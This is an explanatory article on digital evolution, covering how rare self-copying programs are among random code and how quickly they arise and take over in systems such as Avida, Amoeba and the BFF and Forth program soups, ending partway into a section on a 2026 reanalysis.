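# How fast evolutionary search produces self-maintaining software agents

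## What is a self-maintaining program, and how is the speed of evolution measured?

Digital evolution is the study of computer programs that copy themselves, change through copying errors and compete for space inside a computer. Researchers have run digital evolution experiments since 1953, some to study evolution faster than they could with bacteria, others to obtain useful programs without writing them by hand. A self-replicator is a program that writes a working copy of itself into other memory. A self-replicator that mutates and competes inside a virtual computer (a processor and memory simulated in software) is called a digital organism. How fast evolution produces and improves such programs depends heavily on what the programs must be able to do and on how researchers measure time.

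*Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann was interested in self-reproducing machines that could withstand some mutations and pass them on. Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematical biologist in von Neumann's group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, ran the first substantial experiments. According to Dyson's *Barricelli's Universe*, he started the Institute's computer on 3 March 1953 with random numbers drawn from a shuffled deck of playing cards. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) replicated his experiments, which used a row of 512 cells. Each number copied itself as many cells along the row as its own value, and a rule settled collisions, for example by adding the two numbers together or deleting both. Parasites formed, as did groups of numbers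 that reproduced only together and groups that repaired themselves. In *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"* (2026), Taylor and Bianchi say they believe his 1954 paper was the first publication on experiments of this kind. A later line of work, traced in Ofria and Wilke's *Avida*, began with Core War, a game in which programs try to shut one another down in a shared memory. Steen Rasmussen noticed that the most successful programs copied themselves. In 1990 he built a similar system with an unreliable copy command and started it from a simple self-replicator, but the programs copied code into each other until no proper self-replicator was left. The next year Thomas Ray's Tierra, which barred programs from writing into memory they had not reserved, produced the first successful run.

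### Selection without a judge

Suppose a memory has room for 1,000 programs and each needs 100 steps to copy itself. Once the memory is full, every new copy overwrites a program at random. Now a copying error shortens one program's copying loop, so its descendants need only 80 steps. In 400 steps, the old kind goes through four rounds of copying and the new kind through five, which doubles the ratio of new programs to old ones. Overwriting removes both kinds at the same rate, so it doesn't change that ratio. After ten doublings, or about 4,000 steps, the new kind grows from one program in 1,000 to half the memory, unless the first mutant happens to be overwritten before it can spread. If an error instead breaks the copying loop, the program leaves no descendants and stays in memory until another program overwrites it.

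In this example, a program's fitness, meaning its expected rate of leaving copies, depended on how it ran, without anyone scoring it. This is selection by survival. In a genetic algorithm, the experimenter's software grades a batch of candidate solutions, keeps the better ones, varies them and repeats until one is good enough. Genetic programming does the same with programs. These candidates don't need to be able to copy themselves, because the software copies them, so speeds from the two kinds of experiment measure different achievements. Some experiments combine both kinds of selection. Ashford and colleagues report that Barricelli had number-organisms that competed for the same location play a strategy game, and only the winner reproduced.

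The starting point matters as much as the kind of selection. A seeded run begins with a self-replicator that a person wrote, while an unseeded run begins with random code, so only the unseeded run's time includes the wait for the first program that copies itself. Barricelli used playing cards to create a random start, but his rules copied every number automatically. His runs, though unseeded in a loose sense, therefore give no estimate of how long random code takes to start copying itself.

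### Three degrees of self-maintenance

Self-maintenance means keeping one's own working organisation going despite damage, competition and limited resources. The least demanding way to do this is copying. A pattern persists if copies of it appear faster than other programs destroy them, however fragile each copy is. Rasmussen observed this in Core War, where other copies remained when one went down.

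A stricter definition requires a program to withstand or repair damage to its own code. Barricelli's self-repairing groups meet this definition. So would a program that kept working despite what Avida's designers call point mutations, which are random changes to a program's memory while it runs. The longer a program runs, the more of these mutations it undergoes. A lineage can survive such damage by copying quickly, even if no single program resists it. To distinguish repair from replacement, an experimenter has to damage an individual program and watch what happens to it.

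The most demanding degree adds supply, meaning that the program also obtains and budgets the resources it runs on. Cosmos, the system that Taylor (1999) built for *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, is an example of the required set-up. Its programs collect energy tokens from a grid and store them, and the rate at which energy enters the grid limits the size of the population. Taylor concluded from his experiments with Cosmos and the earlier literature that models of this kind, including his own, had several theoretical and methodological shortcomings. He listed the absence of competition for matter or energy among the problems of Tierra-like models.

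Even in Cosmos, the host computer provides the memory, schedules each program's turns on the processor, and supplies the electrical power. The memory holds its contents without any effort by the program, so a stopped program does not decay. Ofria and Wilke mention that with no form of death switched on, a population in Avida can lose all ability to copy itself and still persist, because nothing clears the programs away. Survival in memory is therefore weak evidence of self-maintenance unless something in the experiment would otherwise have destroyed the program.

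The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela set a stricter standard, autopoiesis. The tutorial *Autopoiesis & Enaction* defines an autopoietic system as one that produces the components that realise its organisation. A digital organism does not meet this standard because it writes code but does not produce the processor or memory the code needs to run.

### How Avida works

Several of the best-documented measurements come from Avida, a software platform that Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began in 1993. Each organism's genome is a sequence of instructions from a standard set of 26, which runs on the organism's own virtual processor. The processor has three registers that each hold one 32-bit number, two stacks for further storage, and four pointers into the organism's memory. Any sequence of instructions is legal, so a random change can make a program useless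 but cannot produce a syntax error. This makes evolution much easier than it would be in an ordinary programming language, where random changes can produce syntax errors.

To reproduce, an organism first reserves memory for its offspring. It then runs a loop that copies one instruction per pass from the "read" pointer's position to the "write" pointer's position. Finally, it issues a command that splits off the new genome. Avida blocks the split in some cases, for instance if the offspring would have fewer than ten instructions or if the parent has executed less than half of its own code. If the split succeeds, Avida builds a virtual processor for the offspring and chooses a cell for it.

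Variation comes mainly from the copy command, which occasionally writes a random instruction instead of the correct one. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, set the rate of this error at 0.0025 per instruction copied, and added a 5 per cent chance of one insertion and a 5 per cent chance of one deletion per genome. Their ancestor had 50 instructions, so each copy carried an average of 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 mutations. Fifteen of the instructions did the copying, and the other 35 were filler, where new code could arise without breaking the existing code.

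The population lives on a grid with a fixed number of cells, 3,600 in that experiment. An offspring goes into its parent's cell or one of the eight neighbouring cells, killing any organism already there. By default, organisms cannot read or write one another's genomes, so they compete only for cells and running time.

The experimenter can set goals by rewarding organisms with extra running time. Organisms can read numbers in, compute on them and write out a result. If the result matches one of nine logic functions, the organism and its offspring run faster from the next reproductive cycle on. In the scheme of Lenski and colleagues, the speed-up ranged from a factor of 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for the hardest, EQU, whose output has a 1 wherever two input strings agree. The factors multiply, so an organism that computed all nine functions would be allotted 2^25 (about 34 million)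 times as much running time as an otherwise equal one that computed none. Selection therefore combines a very steep score set by the experimenter with survival, since an organism still has to copy itself to benefit from the extra running time.

Avida measures time in updates. One update passes when the organisms have executed an average of 30 instructions each, even if Avida has divided the instructions unevenly among them.

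### The clocks and why they disagree

Measuring the speed of evolution requires an end point, which can be first appearance, when one working self-replicator exists whether or not it survives, or takeover, when its copies fill most of the population. First appearance is hard to detect because no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever finish a copy. Avida's test environment, as Ofria and Wilke explain, runs a candidate until it produces viable offspring or a time limit expires, so a very slow replicator can be classed as unable to reproduce. If the offspring differs from its parent, the test runs the offspring too, by default for three levels of descent.

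For the unit, experimenters have a choice of several clocks, and one run of Lenski and colleagues is enough to show how they relate. It lasted 100,000 updates, with 3,600 organisms executing 30 instructions each per update:

3,600 × 30 × 100,000 = 1.08 × 10^10 instructions.

The ancestor needed 189 instructions to produce one offspring. At that pace, the run contained about 57 million births, or 15,873 generations. With the error rates above, about a fifth of those births carried a mutation, which gives nearly 12 million new variants. The measured average was 12.2 million different genotypes in runs that rewarded all nine functions. The two figures are close partly by luck, because genomes changed in length as they evolved.

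How many hours a run takes depends on the computer. According to Ofria and Wilke, a desktop computer of the Windows XP era could run 10,000 organisms for 20,000 generations a day, which is 200 million births. At that speed, the run above would take about seven hours. If the computer executed very roughly a billion of its own instructions per second, it would execute some 2.5 × 10^13 in seven hours, more than 2,000 for every instruction executed inside Avida. The extra instructions go to simulating a processor and keeping the records.

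| Clock | What it counts | The run above | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Rounds of 30 instructions per organism, on average | 100,000 | Ignores population size |
| Instructions executed | Steps on the virtual processors | 1.1 × 10^10 | One step can do more in one system than in another |
| Generations | Successive rounds of reproduction | 15,873 at the ancestor's pace | Gets shorter or longer as programs evolve |
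| Programs tested | Different programs that ran | About 12 million | Ignores how long each one ran |
| Hours | Time on a given machine | About 7 (estimate) | Depends on hardware and on the quality of the code |
| FLOP | Arithmetic operations on real numbers | No natural value | Logic on whole numbers contains none |

FLOP (floating-point operations) is the usual unit of computing and the natural one for comparisons with modern AI. But Avida's virtual instructions move and compare whole numbers, so any figure in FLOP depends on a conversion, such as the 2.5 × 10^13 machine instructions above, and could easily be off by a factor of ten.

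Different measures of evolutionary time can give different results even within a single experiment. Lenski and colleagues also ran populations in which only EQU brought a reward. These ran for the same 100,000 updates as the other group but tested three quarters more programs, an average of 21.5 million genotypes, because their genomes stayed smaller and their generations shorter. Generation counts are imprecise too. Ofria and Wilke give the length of this same experiment as approximately 17,000 generations.

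Population size also complicates measuring the speed of evolution. In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown (1994) measured time in updates because an update does not depend on the number of organisms. They trained populations of 400 and 1,600 to add two numbers, and the larger populations succeeded over a wider range of mutation rates by the same deadline. But each update required four times as many instructions in the larger populations. Runs with 6,400 organisms took so much processor time that Adami and Brown could not complete enough of them to report. They also warned against comparing the lifetimes of genotypes in Avida with those in Tierra, which measured time in instructions.

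The number of programs tested is the best measure of how much searching a result took, since it does not depend on the machine and comes closest to the number of attempts. The number of instructions executed is a better measure of how much computation the search used, at least when comparing systems with similar instruction sets. Running time in hours matters to whoever pays for the computer, but the figures quickly become outdated as computers get faster.

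The time evolution takes varies between runs, whichever clock is used. Adami and Brown cite earlier work in which the waiting times between discoveries followed a power law, a distribution with so many very long waits that it has no meaningful average. They instead reported the fraction of runs that had learned the task by a deadline. For example, if six out of ten runs succeed within 10,000 updates, the fraction is 0.6. A single fast run is weak evidence of typical speed, and averaging only the successful runs overstates the speed of evolution.

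## How rare are self-copying programs among random ones?

The simplest estimate of how long an unseeded run must wait for its first self-replicator assumes that random programs are tested one at a time. If a share p of all random programs can replicate, each test succeeds with probability p, so the search takes 1/p tests on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die, on average, to get a six. The number of tests varies widely, with half of such searches ending within about 0.69/p tests and one in twenty needing more than 3/p.

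The estimate assumes that a failed program leaves nothing behind that could help the next one. This is true of random sampling but not of a soup, where programs rewrite one another. *Computational Life* (2024) reports that self-replicators tend to arise in such soups without any explicit scoring.

### Testing every short program

Measuring p, the fraction of random programs that copy themselves, exactly means testing every program, which is feasible only for very short ones. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) did this for Avida, whose 26 instructions allow 26^L different programs of length L. They found no self-replicators among the 8 billion programs of length 7. Adami and LaBar (2015) had already ruled out lengths 5 and 6 in *From Entropy to Information*. Of the roughly 2.09 × 10^11 programs of length 8, exactly 914 can replicate. That is about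 one in 228 million, so a random search would have to test that many programs, on average, to find one.

Adami and LaBar let each program execute 20 instructions for every instruction it contained, so a program of length 8 could execute 160 before its lifetime ended. Its offspring also had to be viable, as in Avida's usual test. Many programs divided in time but left two halves that could not reproduce.

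If nearly every random program runs to its lifetime limit without dividing, finding one self-replicator of length 8 takes about 228 million programs × 160 instructions each = 3.7 × 10^10 virtual instructions. This is a little over three times as many as in the run by Lenski and colleagues described earlier, and a desktop computer of the Windows XP era would have taken about a day to execute them.

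The absence of self-copying programs at length 7 may be due to a limit in the software. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, put the shortest offspring that Avida allows at eight instructions, and they used the same version of the software as the complete count. Ofria and Wilke give the minimum as ten. With a looser limit, some shorter program might copy itself.

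All 914 replicators contain the three instructions that reserve memory, copy and split off the offspring, but they repeat the copy instruction in one of two ways. Three quarters contain a test (written f) and a jump to a marked position (g). The rest contain a different jump (h), which moves execution by a distance stored in a register. C G and colleagues found none that mixed the two designs, which they name the fg and hc families after the pairs of instructions typical of each.

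### Measuring rarity as information

The share of replicators can also be written as an amount of information. If N is the number of programs of a given length, N_e the number of them that replicate, and D the number of instructions in the set, Adami and LaBar define the information content as

I = −log_D(N_e / N).

For the complete count in Avida, this gives

I = −log_26(914 / 26^8) = 8 − log_26(914) ≈ 8 − 2.09 = 5.91.

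The unit is the information in one instruction, which is about 4.7 bits for a set of 26, so the total is close to 28 bits. Rearranging the formula gives the probability of finding a replicator by chance, p = 26^−I. Replicators of length 8 are as rare as they would be if just under six positions each needed one particular instruction and the rest could hold anything. Only three instructions occur in every replicator and the others depend on the design, so the figure measures rarity, not the number of required instructions.

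A random sample agrees well with the complete count. Before the count, Adami and LaBar had tested a billion random programs of length 8 and found six replicators, from which they estimated an information content of 5.81 ± 0.13 mers. At the true share, a billion programs would contain four or five replicators on average, so finding six is unsurprising. This agreement is reassuring for longer programs, where sampling is the only option.

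The figure of 5.9 depends on the instruction set. Adami and LaBar note that if a single instruction meant "replicate the entire sequence", replicators would be very easy to find. Avida does not go that far, but its copy instruction does work that would otherwise take several instructions. The measure counts only what must arise by chance beyond what the designers built in. Avida's designers have also changed the instruction set since 1993, so the figure applies to only one version of the software.

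### Two very different waiting times for length 15

For a long time, the designers of Avida did not expect chance to produce a replicator, so they wrote the ancestors for their experiments by hand. A simple calculation seemed to support their expectation. One standard ancestor has 15 instructions, and a random program of that length matches it with probability 26^−15, or about 6 × 10^−22. Adami and LaBar calculated that a thousand processors, each testing a million programs per second, would need about 50,000 years to find it.

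They then tested a billion random programs of length 15 and found 58 different replicators, or one in 17 million. At the same assumed speed of a million programs per second, a single processor would find one about every 17 seconds.

Both figures are correct, because 50,000 years is the wait for one particular program and 17 seconds is the wait for any program that replicates. There are about 1.7 × 10^21 programs of length 15, so if 58 in a billion replicate, there are about 10^14 replicators. Many of them differ only in instructions that don't affect replication. In Avida's notation, which writes each instruction as a letter, two of the 58 are wtnvfgnxgbsoplp and vnwdfgxgbyeevbg. Both contain w (reserve memory) and v (copy), followed by fg, x (split off the offspring) and gb, with unrelated instructions in between and at the end.

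The chance that a random program copies itself depends on how much of it has to be right, and extra length by itself doesn't lower that chance. Adami and LaBar illustrate this with the word "origins". Suppose a string of letters replicated whenever it contained that word. A random string of 7 letters would have one chance in 8 billion of replicating, but a string of 1,000 letters would have a much better chance, because the word could begin at almost any position.

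| Length | Random programs tested | Replicators found | One in | Information, in instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.09 × 10^11 (all) | 914 | 228 million | 5.91 |
| 15 | 1 billion | 58 | 17 million | 5.11 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 106 | 9 million | 4.93 |
| 100 | 300 million | 17 | 18 million | 5.10 |

Replicators become more common up to length 30 and seem to become rarer again by length 100, although 17 finds are too few to be sure. Adami and LaBar suggest that some instructions may prevent replication wherever they appear. The longer a random program is, the more likely it is to contain one of them, and this eventually outweighs the benefit of having more places for the copying code.

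The number of replicators depends on whether a replicator must copy itself exactly. LaBar and colleagues checked what each replicator produced with all mutations switched off. The six of length 8 copied themselves exactly, but none of those of length 15 or 30 did. Their offspring differed from them, usually by being shorter, and these offspring could go on replicating. LaBar and colleagues call the parents proto-replicators. If a self-replicator must produce an exact copy, the billion random programs of length 15 contained none. The looser count, which includes proto-replicators, is the relevant one for starting evolution, since a proto-replicator leaves a growing line of descendants.

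### A better mix of instructions

So far, every instruction has been equally likely at every position. Replicators use some instructions far more than others, so drawing instructions in similar proportions should improve the odds of finding one. Adami and LaBar call this a biased typewriter, by analogy with monkeys whose typewriters produce more e's than q's. When letters are drawn at their English frequencies instead of uniformly, the expected number of times "origins" appears among a billion random seven-letter strings rises from about 0.12 to 1.5, and Adami and LaBar found it twice.

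For Avida, they counted how often each of the 26 instructions occurred in the 58 replicators of length 15, then generated another billion programs with those frequencies. Of these, 14,495 could replicate (one in 69,000), 250 times as many as before.

Their theory predicts part of this gain. Let H be the evenness of the mix (its entropy), on a scale where 1 means that all instructions are equally common. A random sequence of length L then contains L × H instructions' worth of randomness in place of L, so the search concentrates on a smaller region of the space of programs. If that region contains the replicators, their share rises by a factor of

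E = D^(L(1 − H)).

With H = 0.91 and L = 15, the factor is 26^1.35, or about 81. The measured gain was three times larger. Adami and LaBar attribute the difference to simplifications in the formula, which ignores that some instructions tend to occur together and that instruction frequencies vary by position.

A less even mix of instructions helps only if the frequencies suit replicators. For example, leaving out the instruction that splits off the offspring would make the mix less even, but then no program could replicate. Frequencies taken from real replicators also work less well for programs of a different length. For programs of length 8, frequencies from the six replicators of that length yielded 230 replicators per 100 million programs, whereas frequencies from replicators of length 15 yielded about 16. Repeating the procedure, using the replicators found in each round to set the frequencies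 for the next, increased the yield further, but by less each time.

Using the method to find a first replicator is circular, because the frequencies come from replicators that an ordinary search has already found. It would shorten the wait only if something other than a replicator shifted the mix of building blocks toward those frequencies. Adami and LaBar suggested that this could happen in a chemistry where molecules that cannot copy themselves speed up the formation of others, changing which building blocks are common.

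### Other instruction sets: Koza and Amoeba

John Koza, who developed genetic programming, searched random programs for self-replicators two decades before the Avida counts. His programs were written in Lisp, a language in which a program is a nested list of functions and their inputs. Koza (1994), in *Spontaneous emergence of self-replicating and evolutionarily self-improving computer programs*, describes starting with primitive elements that could only attach themselves to one another. Some of the programs that emerged reproduced alone, and others combined parts of two parents. According to Sipper (1998), in *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication*, Koza found a few self-replicators among 12.5 million randomly generated programs and estimated the probability of spontaneous emergence at between 10^−6 and 10^−9 for function sets like his.

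In Avida, the share of programs that copy themselves is 4.4 × 10^−9 at length 8 and 5.8 × 10^−8 at length 15, both within Koza's range. This doesn't establish a general law, because people chose the elements in both cases, and researchers choose elements that give replication some chance of happening. Koza's range also spans a factor of a thousand, so a search that takes a minute at one end would take most of a day at the other.

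Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories looked for spontaneous replicators inside a running population. His first paper on the subject was *The spontaneous generation of digital "Life"* (1996). His system, Amoeba, resembles Tierra but starts without a hand-written ancestor. A *New Scientist* article from April 1996, quoted in Tyler's *Modelling of abiogenesis* (1996), describes a memory of 1,000 slots, where 700 held random instructions and 300 were empty.

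A later version had 32 instructions, chosen so that a random program would need nine essential ones to replicate. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports that colonies formed in which each member had only seven. An instruction pointer marks which instruction runs next. Colony members shared these pointers with their neighbours, so an individual member didn't need the code for holding on to its own. Colonies typically contained about 200 self-replicating members.

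A replicator that needs only seven essential instructions is much more likely to arise by chance than one that needs nine. If each instruction had to be in one particular place, all nine would come up once in 32^9 (3.5 × 10^13) attempts and all seven once in 32^7 (3.4 × 10^10), which is 1,024 times as often. These figures are probably far too high, for the same reason as the 50,000 years in Avida, but the ratio shows how much a program gains when its surroundings do part of the copying work. Testing random programs each in its own chamber would never reveal this kind of replicator.

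The 32-instruction set of the later Amoeba is computationally universal, so programs built from it can in principle carry out any computation. Researchers had expected such changes to make a chance replicator highly unlikely. In *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017) found that replicators emerged anyway, in three stages. First, the mix of instructions in memory became uneven. Short blocks of instructions then spread through memory, and finally some of these blocks combined into self-replicators. Greenbaum and Pargellis point out that Amoeba has no write protection, so code that cannot copy itself can still change the memory around it. The first stage resembles the biased typewriter, except that here the programs themselves produced the bias. In a system like this, 1/p calculated from a uniform mix of instructions can badly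 overstate the wait for a replicator.

### Can chance replicators evolve?

A self-copying program can hardly evolve if every mutation destroys it. The ancestors that people wrote for Avida could evolve, but possibly because of their design. LaBar and colleagues therefore tested whether the 170 replicators among their three billion random programs could evolve too. Of these, 6 had length 8, 58 had length 15 and 106 had length 30. Each replicator founded ten populations of 3,600 organisms, which evolved for 1,000 generations with faster replication as the only advantage.

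Most of the replicators more than doubled their fitness. About 3 per cent did not, and LaBar and colleagues call these evolutionarily sterile. The label is somewhat harsh, because it would also apply to a replicator whose fitness rose by half.

LaBar and colleagues also tested whether the 58 replicators of length 15 could evolve any of the nine logic functions that Avida rewards. They again ran ten populations for each replicator, each with 10,000 programs, for 10,000 generations. All 58 acquired at least one function in at least one population, and most acquired several. The hand-written ancestor of the same length did worst, gaining functions in only one of its ten populations. This may be because chance replicators change their own length as they copy, which gives selection more variation to act on, but the experiment did not isolate this cause.

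The results for the complete set of length 8 are less favourable. C G and colleagues let each of the 914 replicators found ten populations of 3,600 organisms, which ran for 20,000 updates with the nine functions rewarded. Almost all replicators became fitter, but the fg family improved much more than the hc family, and its genomes grew longer, which left room for new code. Only fg-replicators gained new functions, though in their discussion C G and colleagues say only that hc-replicators failed to do so in most populations. The runs were also only a fifth as long as those of Lenski and colleagues. If only the fg family counts as a useful starting point, the wait at length 8 rises from 228 million programs to about 300 million, a small increase compared with the rarity of replication itself.

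More importantly, a lineage apparently cannot change family easily. C G and colleagues linked any two replicators that differed by a single instruction and obtained 41 separate clusters, none of which contained both families. Twenty clusters were single isolated programs, while four large ones held almost three quarters of all replicators. Selection within a large cluster has far more replicators within reach than a random search does. A program of length 8 has 8 × 25 = 200 neighbours that differ from it in one instruction, and in a large cluster several of these are replicators. A set of 200 random programs has only about a one-in-a-million chance of containing one. Longer genomes may open routes between clusters that do not exist at length 8.

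C G and colleagues also ran 200 competitions, each starting with ten copies of every replicator in one population and lasting 50,000 updates. In about 65 per cent of the runs, the most common program at the end descended from one of just three ancestors: vvwfgxgb, vwvfgxgb and wvvfgxgb. All three belong to the fg family and are among the fittest of the 914 replicators. Each contains the copy instruction twice, which probably lets it copy two instructions per pass through its loop. When many replicators compete, a fast one that can also evolve further tends to win. But when replicators are as rare as they are in random samples, the first to appear can fill the memory before it has a rival, and at length 8 there is about a one in four chance that it belongs to the hc family.

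## How soon do self-copying programs take over a soup of random code?

Programs in a soup rewrite one another, so the rarity of replicators among random programs is not enough to determine how soon they will appear. In *Computational Life*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and seven colleagues measured how long such a soup takes to fill with self-replicators. Their main experiment used BFF, a language adapted from Brainfuck, which has one-character commands and was designed to be hard to program in.

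### One epoch of the BFF soup

The soup starts as 2^17 (131,072) programs of 64 random bytes each. In every epoch, the software does the following:

1. It pairs the programs at random and joins each pair end to end, which makes a tape of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the tape as a single program from the first byte until the code ends, hits an error or reaches a step limit. The commands read and write the same tape they are stored on, so the code can change itself and its partner.
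3. It cuts the tape in the middle and returns both halves to the soup in their new state.
4. It occasionally replaces a byte with a random one, which serves as mutation.

The procedure does not score or copy programs. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands and the rest do nothing, so a random program contains two or three commands on average. The commands use two heads, which mark positions on the tape and both start at the first byte. Four commands move a head one step left or right, two raise or lower a byte by one, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and a pair of brackets makes a loop.

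Five of these commands, `[{.>]`, are enough for a copying loop. The `{` moves the second head one step to the left, which on the first pass wraps it around from the left end of the tape to byte 128 at the right end. The `.` copies the byte under the first head to the second head's position, and the `>` moves the first head one step to the right. The `]` jumps back to the start of the loop unless the byte now under the first head is zero. The loop therefore copies byte 1 to position 128, byte 2 to position 127, and so on. After 64 passes of four commands each, the partner's half of the tape holds a mirror image of the program.

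A mirror image usually doesn't work as a program, because its loop is written backwards. But if the 64 bytes read the same in both directions, with `[{.>]` at one end and `]>.{[` at the other, the mirror image is an exact copy. *Computational Life* illustrates replication with such a palindrome. To copy in the original direction, a program would first have to move one head 64 steps, which takes either 64 commands or another loop.

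The same loop can destroy the replicator when the replicator is second in the pair. The heads still start at the far left, so the loop copies the partner's bytes over the replicator unless the partner's code moves the heads or stops the run.

### How the team recognised a takeover

In 2024 the *Computational Life* team had no reliable test for a single self-replicator. Comparing the two halves of a tape was not enough, because a program might copy only 13 of its bytes or put its copy in a shifted position. Ettore Randazzo and Luca Versari, who co-wrote the paper, explained in an interview that it is much easier to tell whether a soup is full of replicators than whether one program is a replicator.

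They therefore measured the whole soup in two ways and took the difference. The first measure is the number of bits per byte needed to encode the soup using only the frequency of each byte value. The second is the number of bits per byte after compression, which also exploits repeated sequences. In a random soup both are close to 8, so the difference is close to zero. When copies of one program fill the soup, the byte frequencies can stay varied while the compressed size falls sharply, so the difference rises sharply. A soup of a single repeated byte would score zero, because both measures would be low.

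As a check, the team once gave each of the 8.4 million bytes in the starting soup a unique label, which copy operations carried along with the byte. The number of different labels fell sharply when replicators arose, in line with the compression measure. Both methods detect takeover, but a replicator that dies out within a few epochs leaves almost no trace in either.

### How long takeover takes in BFF

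Self-replicators took over 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. One epoch contains 65,536 interactions, so this is

65,536 × 16,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10^9 interactions per run.

Before self-copying programs take over, most interactions take little compute, because the interpreter reads through 128 bytes, most of which do nothing. It reads something like 10^11 bytes in total before the takeover.

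The mix of bytes in the soup changes before self-copying programs take over. Randazzo and Versari showed a run in which every byte value at first made up less than half a per cent of the soup. After a few thousand rounds, some made up 2 per cent, and later a command that moves a head reached almost 5 per cent. Commands for copying, looping and moving the heads became common, while those that raise or lower a byte became rare. Randazzo and Versari suggested that copy commands tend to copy other copy commands, whereas a command that alters bytes tends to ruin the code around it. Amoeba's memory went through a similar stage before its first replicators appeared.

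The takeover itself is abrupt. In the magazine Nautilus, Agüera y Arcas describes an early run on his laptop that used thousands of programs and a version of BFF with only seven commands. Imperfect replicators began to overwrite one another after about 2 million interactions. At about 5.6 million, a replicator that copied all 64 bytes emerged and spread, and the number of operations per interaction rose from a few to thousands. He interprets this as symbiosis, in which partial replicators combine into a complete one.

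### What the 2024 team removed, and what it concluded

A takeover might come from a replicator already present in the starting soup, from mutation, or from programs rewriting one another. To test the first possibility, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues checked 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found that replicators had taken over only 3 of them. A replicator that doubles every epoch needs about 17 epochs to fill a soup of 2^17 programs, so one present at the start would have had plenty of time.

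A replicator can also fail to spread, so the researchers planted one in the starting soup and repeated the test. It took over within 128 epochs in 22 per cent of runs. Being paired second may explain many of the failures. If replicators that arise by chance spread as well as the planted one, then about 0.3/22, or 1.4 per cent, of the random soups contained one at the start. That would be one in roughly 10 million random programs. The true share could be much lower, because the three early takeovers might have begun with replicators that formed after the start.

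The timing fits that possibility. If takeover is equally likely in every epoch and happens in 40 per cent of runs within 16,000 epochs, it should happen in four runs in 1,000 within the first 128. The average wait would then be about 31,000 epochs, or 2 × 10^9 interactions. Two data points are too few to establish that the chance is constant, but they give no sign that luck at the start matters.

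The team then switched off mutation and fixed the pattern of pairings in advance, so that only the initial bytes were random. Replicators took over in about half the runs, at least as many as with mutation. In the interview, Randazzo and Versari said that mutation isn't necessary but speeds the process up. This comparison supports the claim that mutation isn't necessary, but not the claim that it speeds the process up.

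From these results, *Computational Life* concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other. The experiments show that neither a lucky start nor mutation is required, but they don't show that interaction finds replicators faster than blind search would. The team never ran a search without interaction for comparison, and it counted takeovers rather than the first appearance of a replicator.

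### Forth is faster, and SUBLEQ never gets there

The choice of language has a larger effect on how soon replicators take over than anything the team removed from BFF. In a soup of programs written in Forth, a language whose commands take their inputs from a stack, replicators took over most runs within 1,000 epochs. For a soup the same size as BFF's, 1,000 epochs is about 6.6 × 10^7 interactions, a sixteenth of what BFF needed for takeovers in 40 per cent of runs.

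A second Forth experiment used one long tape instead of separate programs. The interpreter started at a random point on the tape, ran for a while, then restarted somewhere else. Replicators took over after about 180 billion instructions, or about a minute of computing. That is nearly five times the estimated 37 billion virtual instructions needed to find one eight-instruction replicator in Avida by random search, though Forth and Avida instructions do different amounts of work.

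SUBLEQ has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. Any computation can be written in it, including self-replication, and the team wrote a 60-byte copier by hand. They also wrote a 25-byte copier in a variant, RSUBLEQ4. No replicator arose on its own in either language.

The length of the copier is probably a large part of the reason SUBLEQ soups have not produced a replicator. One particular sequence of 25 bytes comes up by chance about once in 10^60 attempts. Many different programs may do the same job, and in Avida such variety made a replicator of length 15 about 10^14 times as easy to find as one particular ancestor. In SUBLEQ, variety would have to improve the odds by a factor of around 10^50 for a replicator to be likely in ten billion attempts. No one has yet run a SUBLEQ soup long enough for a replicator to appear, but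 this doesn't prove that one never would.

### What makes a language favourable

Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, prove that a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by one local rule, can be able to carry out every possible computation without supporting self-replication. They construct an automaton in which moving heads read and write cells, and each head alone can carry out any computation. The heads mark the cells they leave, and a head stops for good if it comes close to another or enters a cell another has marked. Information never passes between heads, so a head can copy stretches of its own tape but can't produce or recruit another working head. Cotler and colleagues show that no pattern in this automaton can multiply and remain active.

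The proof doesn't cover BFF or SUBLEQ, and it can't explain why the SUBLEQ soups failed, since SUBLEQ replicators exist and the difficulty is finding one. Cotler and colleagues also make a general remark about program-based systems that is more useful for soups. The interpreter supplies most of the machinery for building an organism, so the replicator mainly has to copy its description. BFF's interpreter runs whatever bytes it receives, and it joins two programs so that each can access the other's memory. Replicators are more likely to arise in a language whose interpreter leaves little of the machinery to form by chance.

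Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied a soup of programs for the Z80, a microprocessor from 1976, in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They found that long copiers without loops appeared first, and that shorter ones that used the Z80's single built-in instruction for copying a block of memory later replaced them.

The language's tolerance for random code also matters. Randazzo and Versari said they chose Brainfuck over a language like C++ partly because they wanted the interpreter to be as permissive as possible. If most random programs stopped with an error, almost nothing would happen in the soup. Avida gets the same advantage by making every sequence of instructions legal.

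### Finding the first replicator: the 2026 reanalysis

By July 2026, the Google team had a test for individual replicators, so it could investigate when the first one appeared. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including Agüera y Arcas, compared the soup with random search. They credit Vassilis Papadopoulos with pointing out to them how quickly random search finds replicators.

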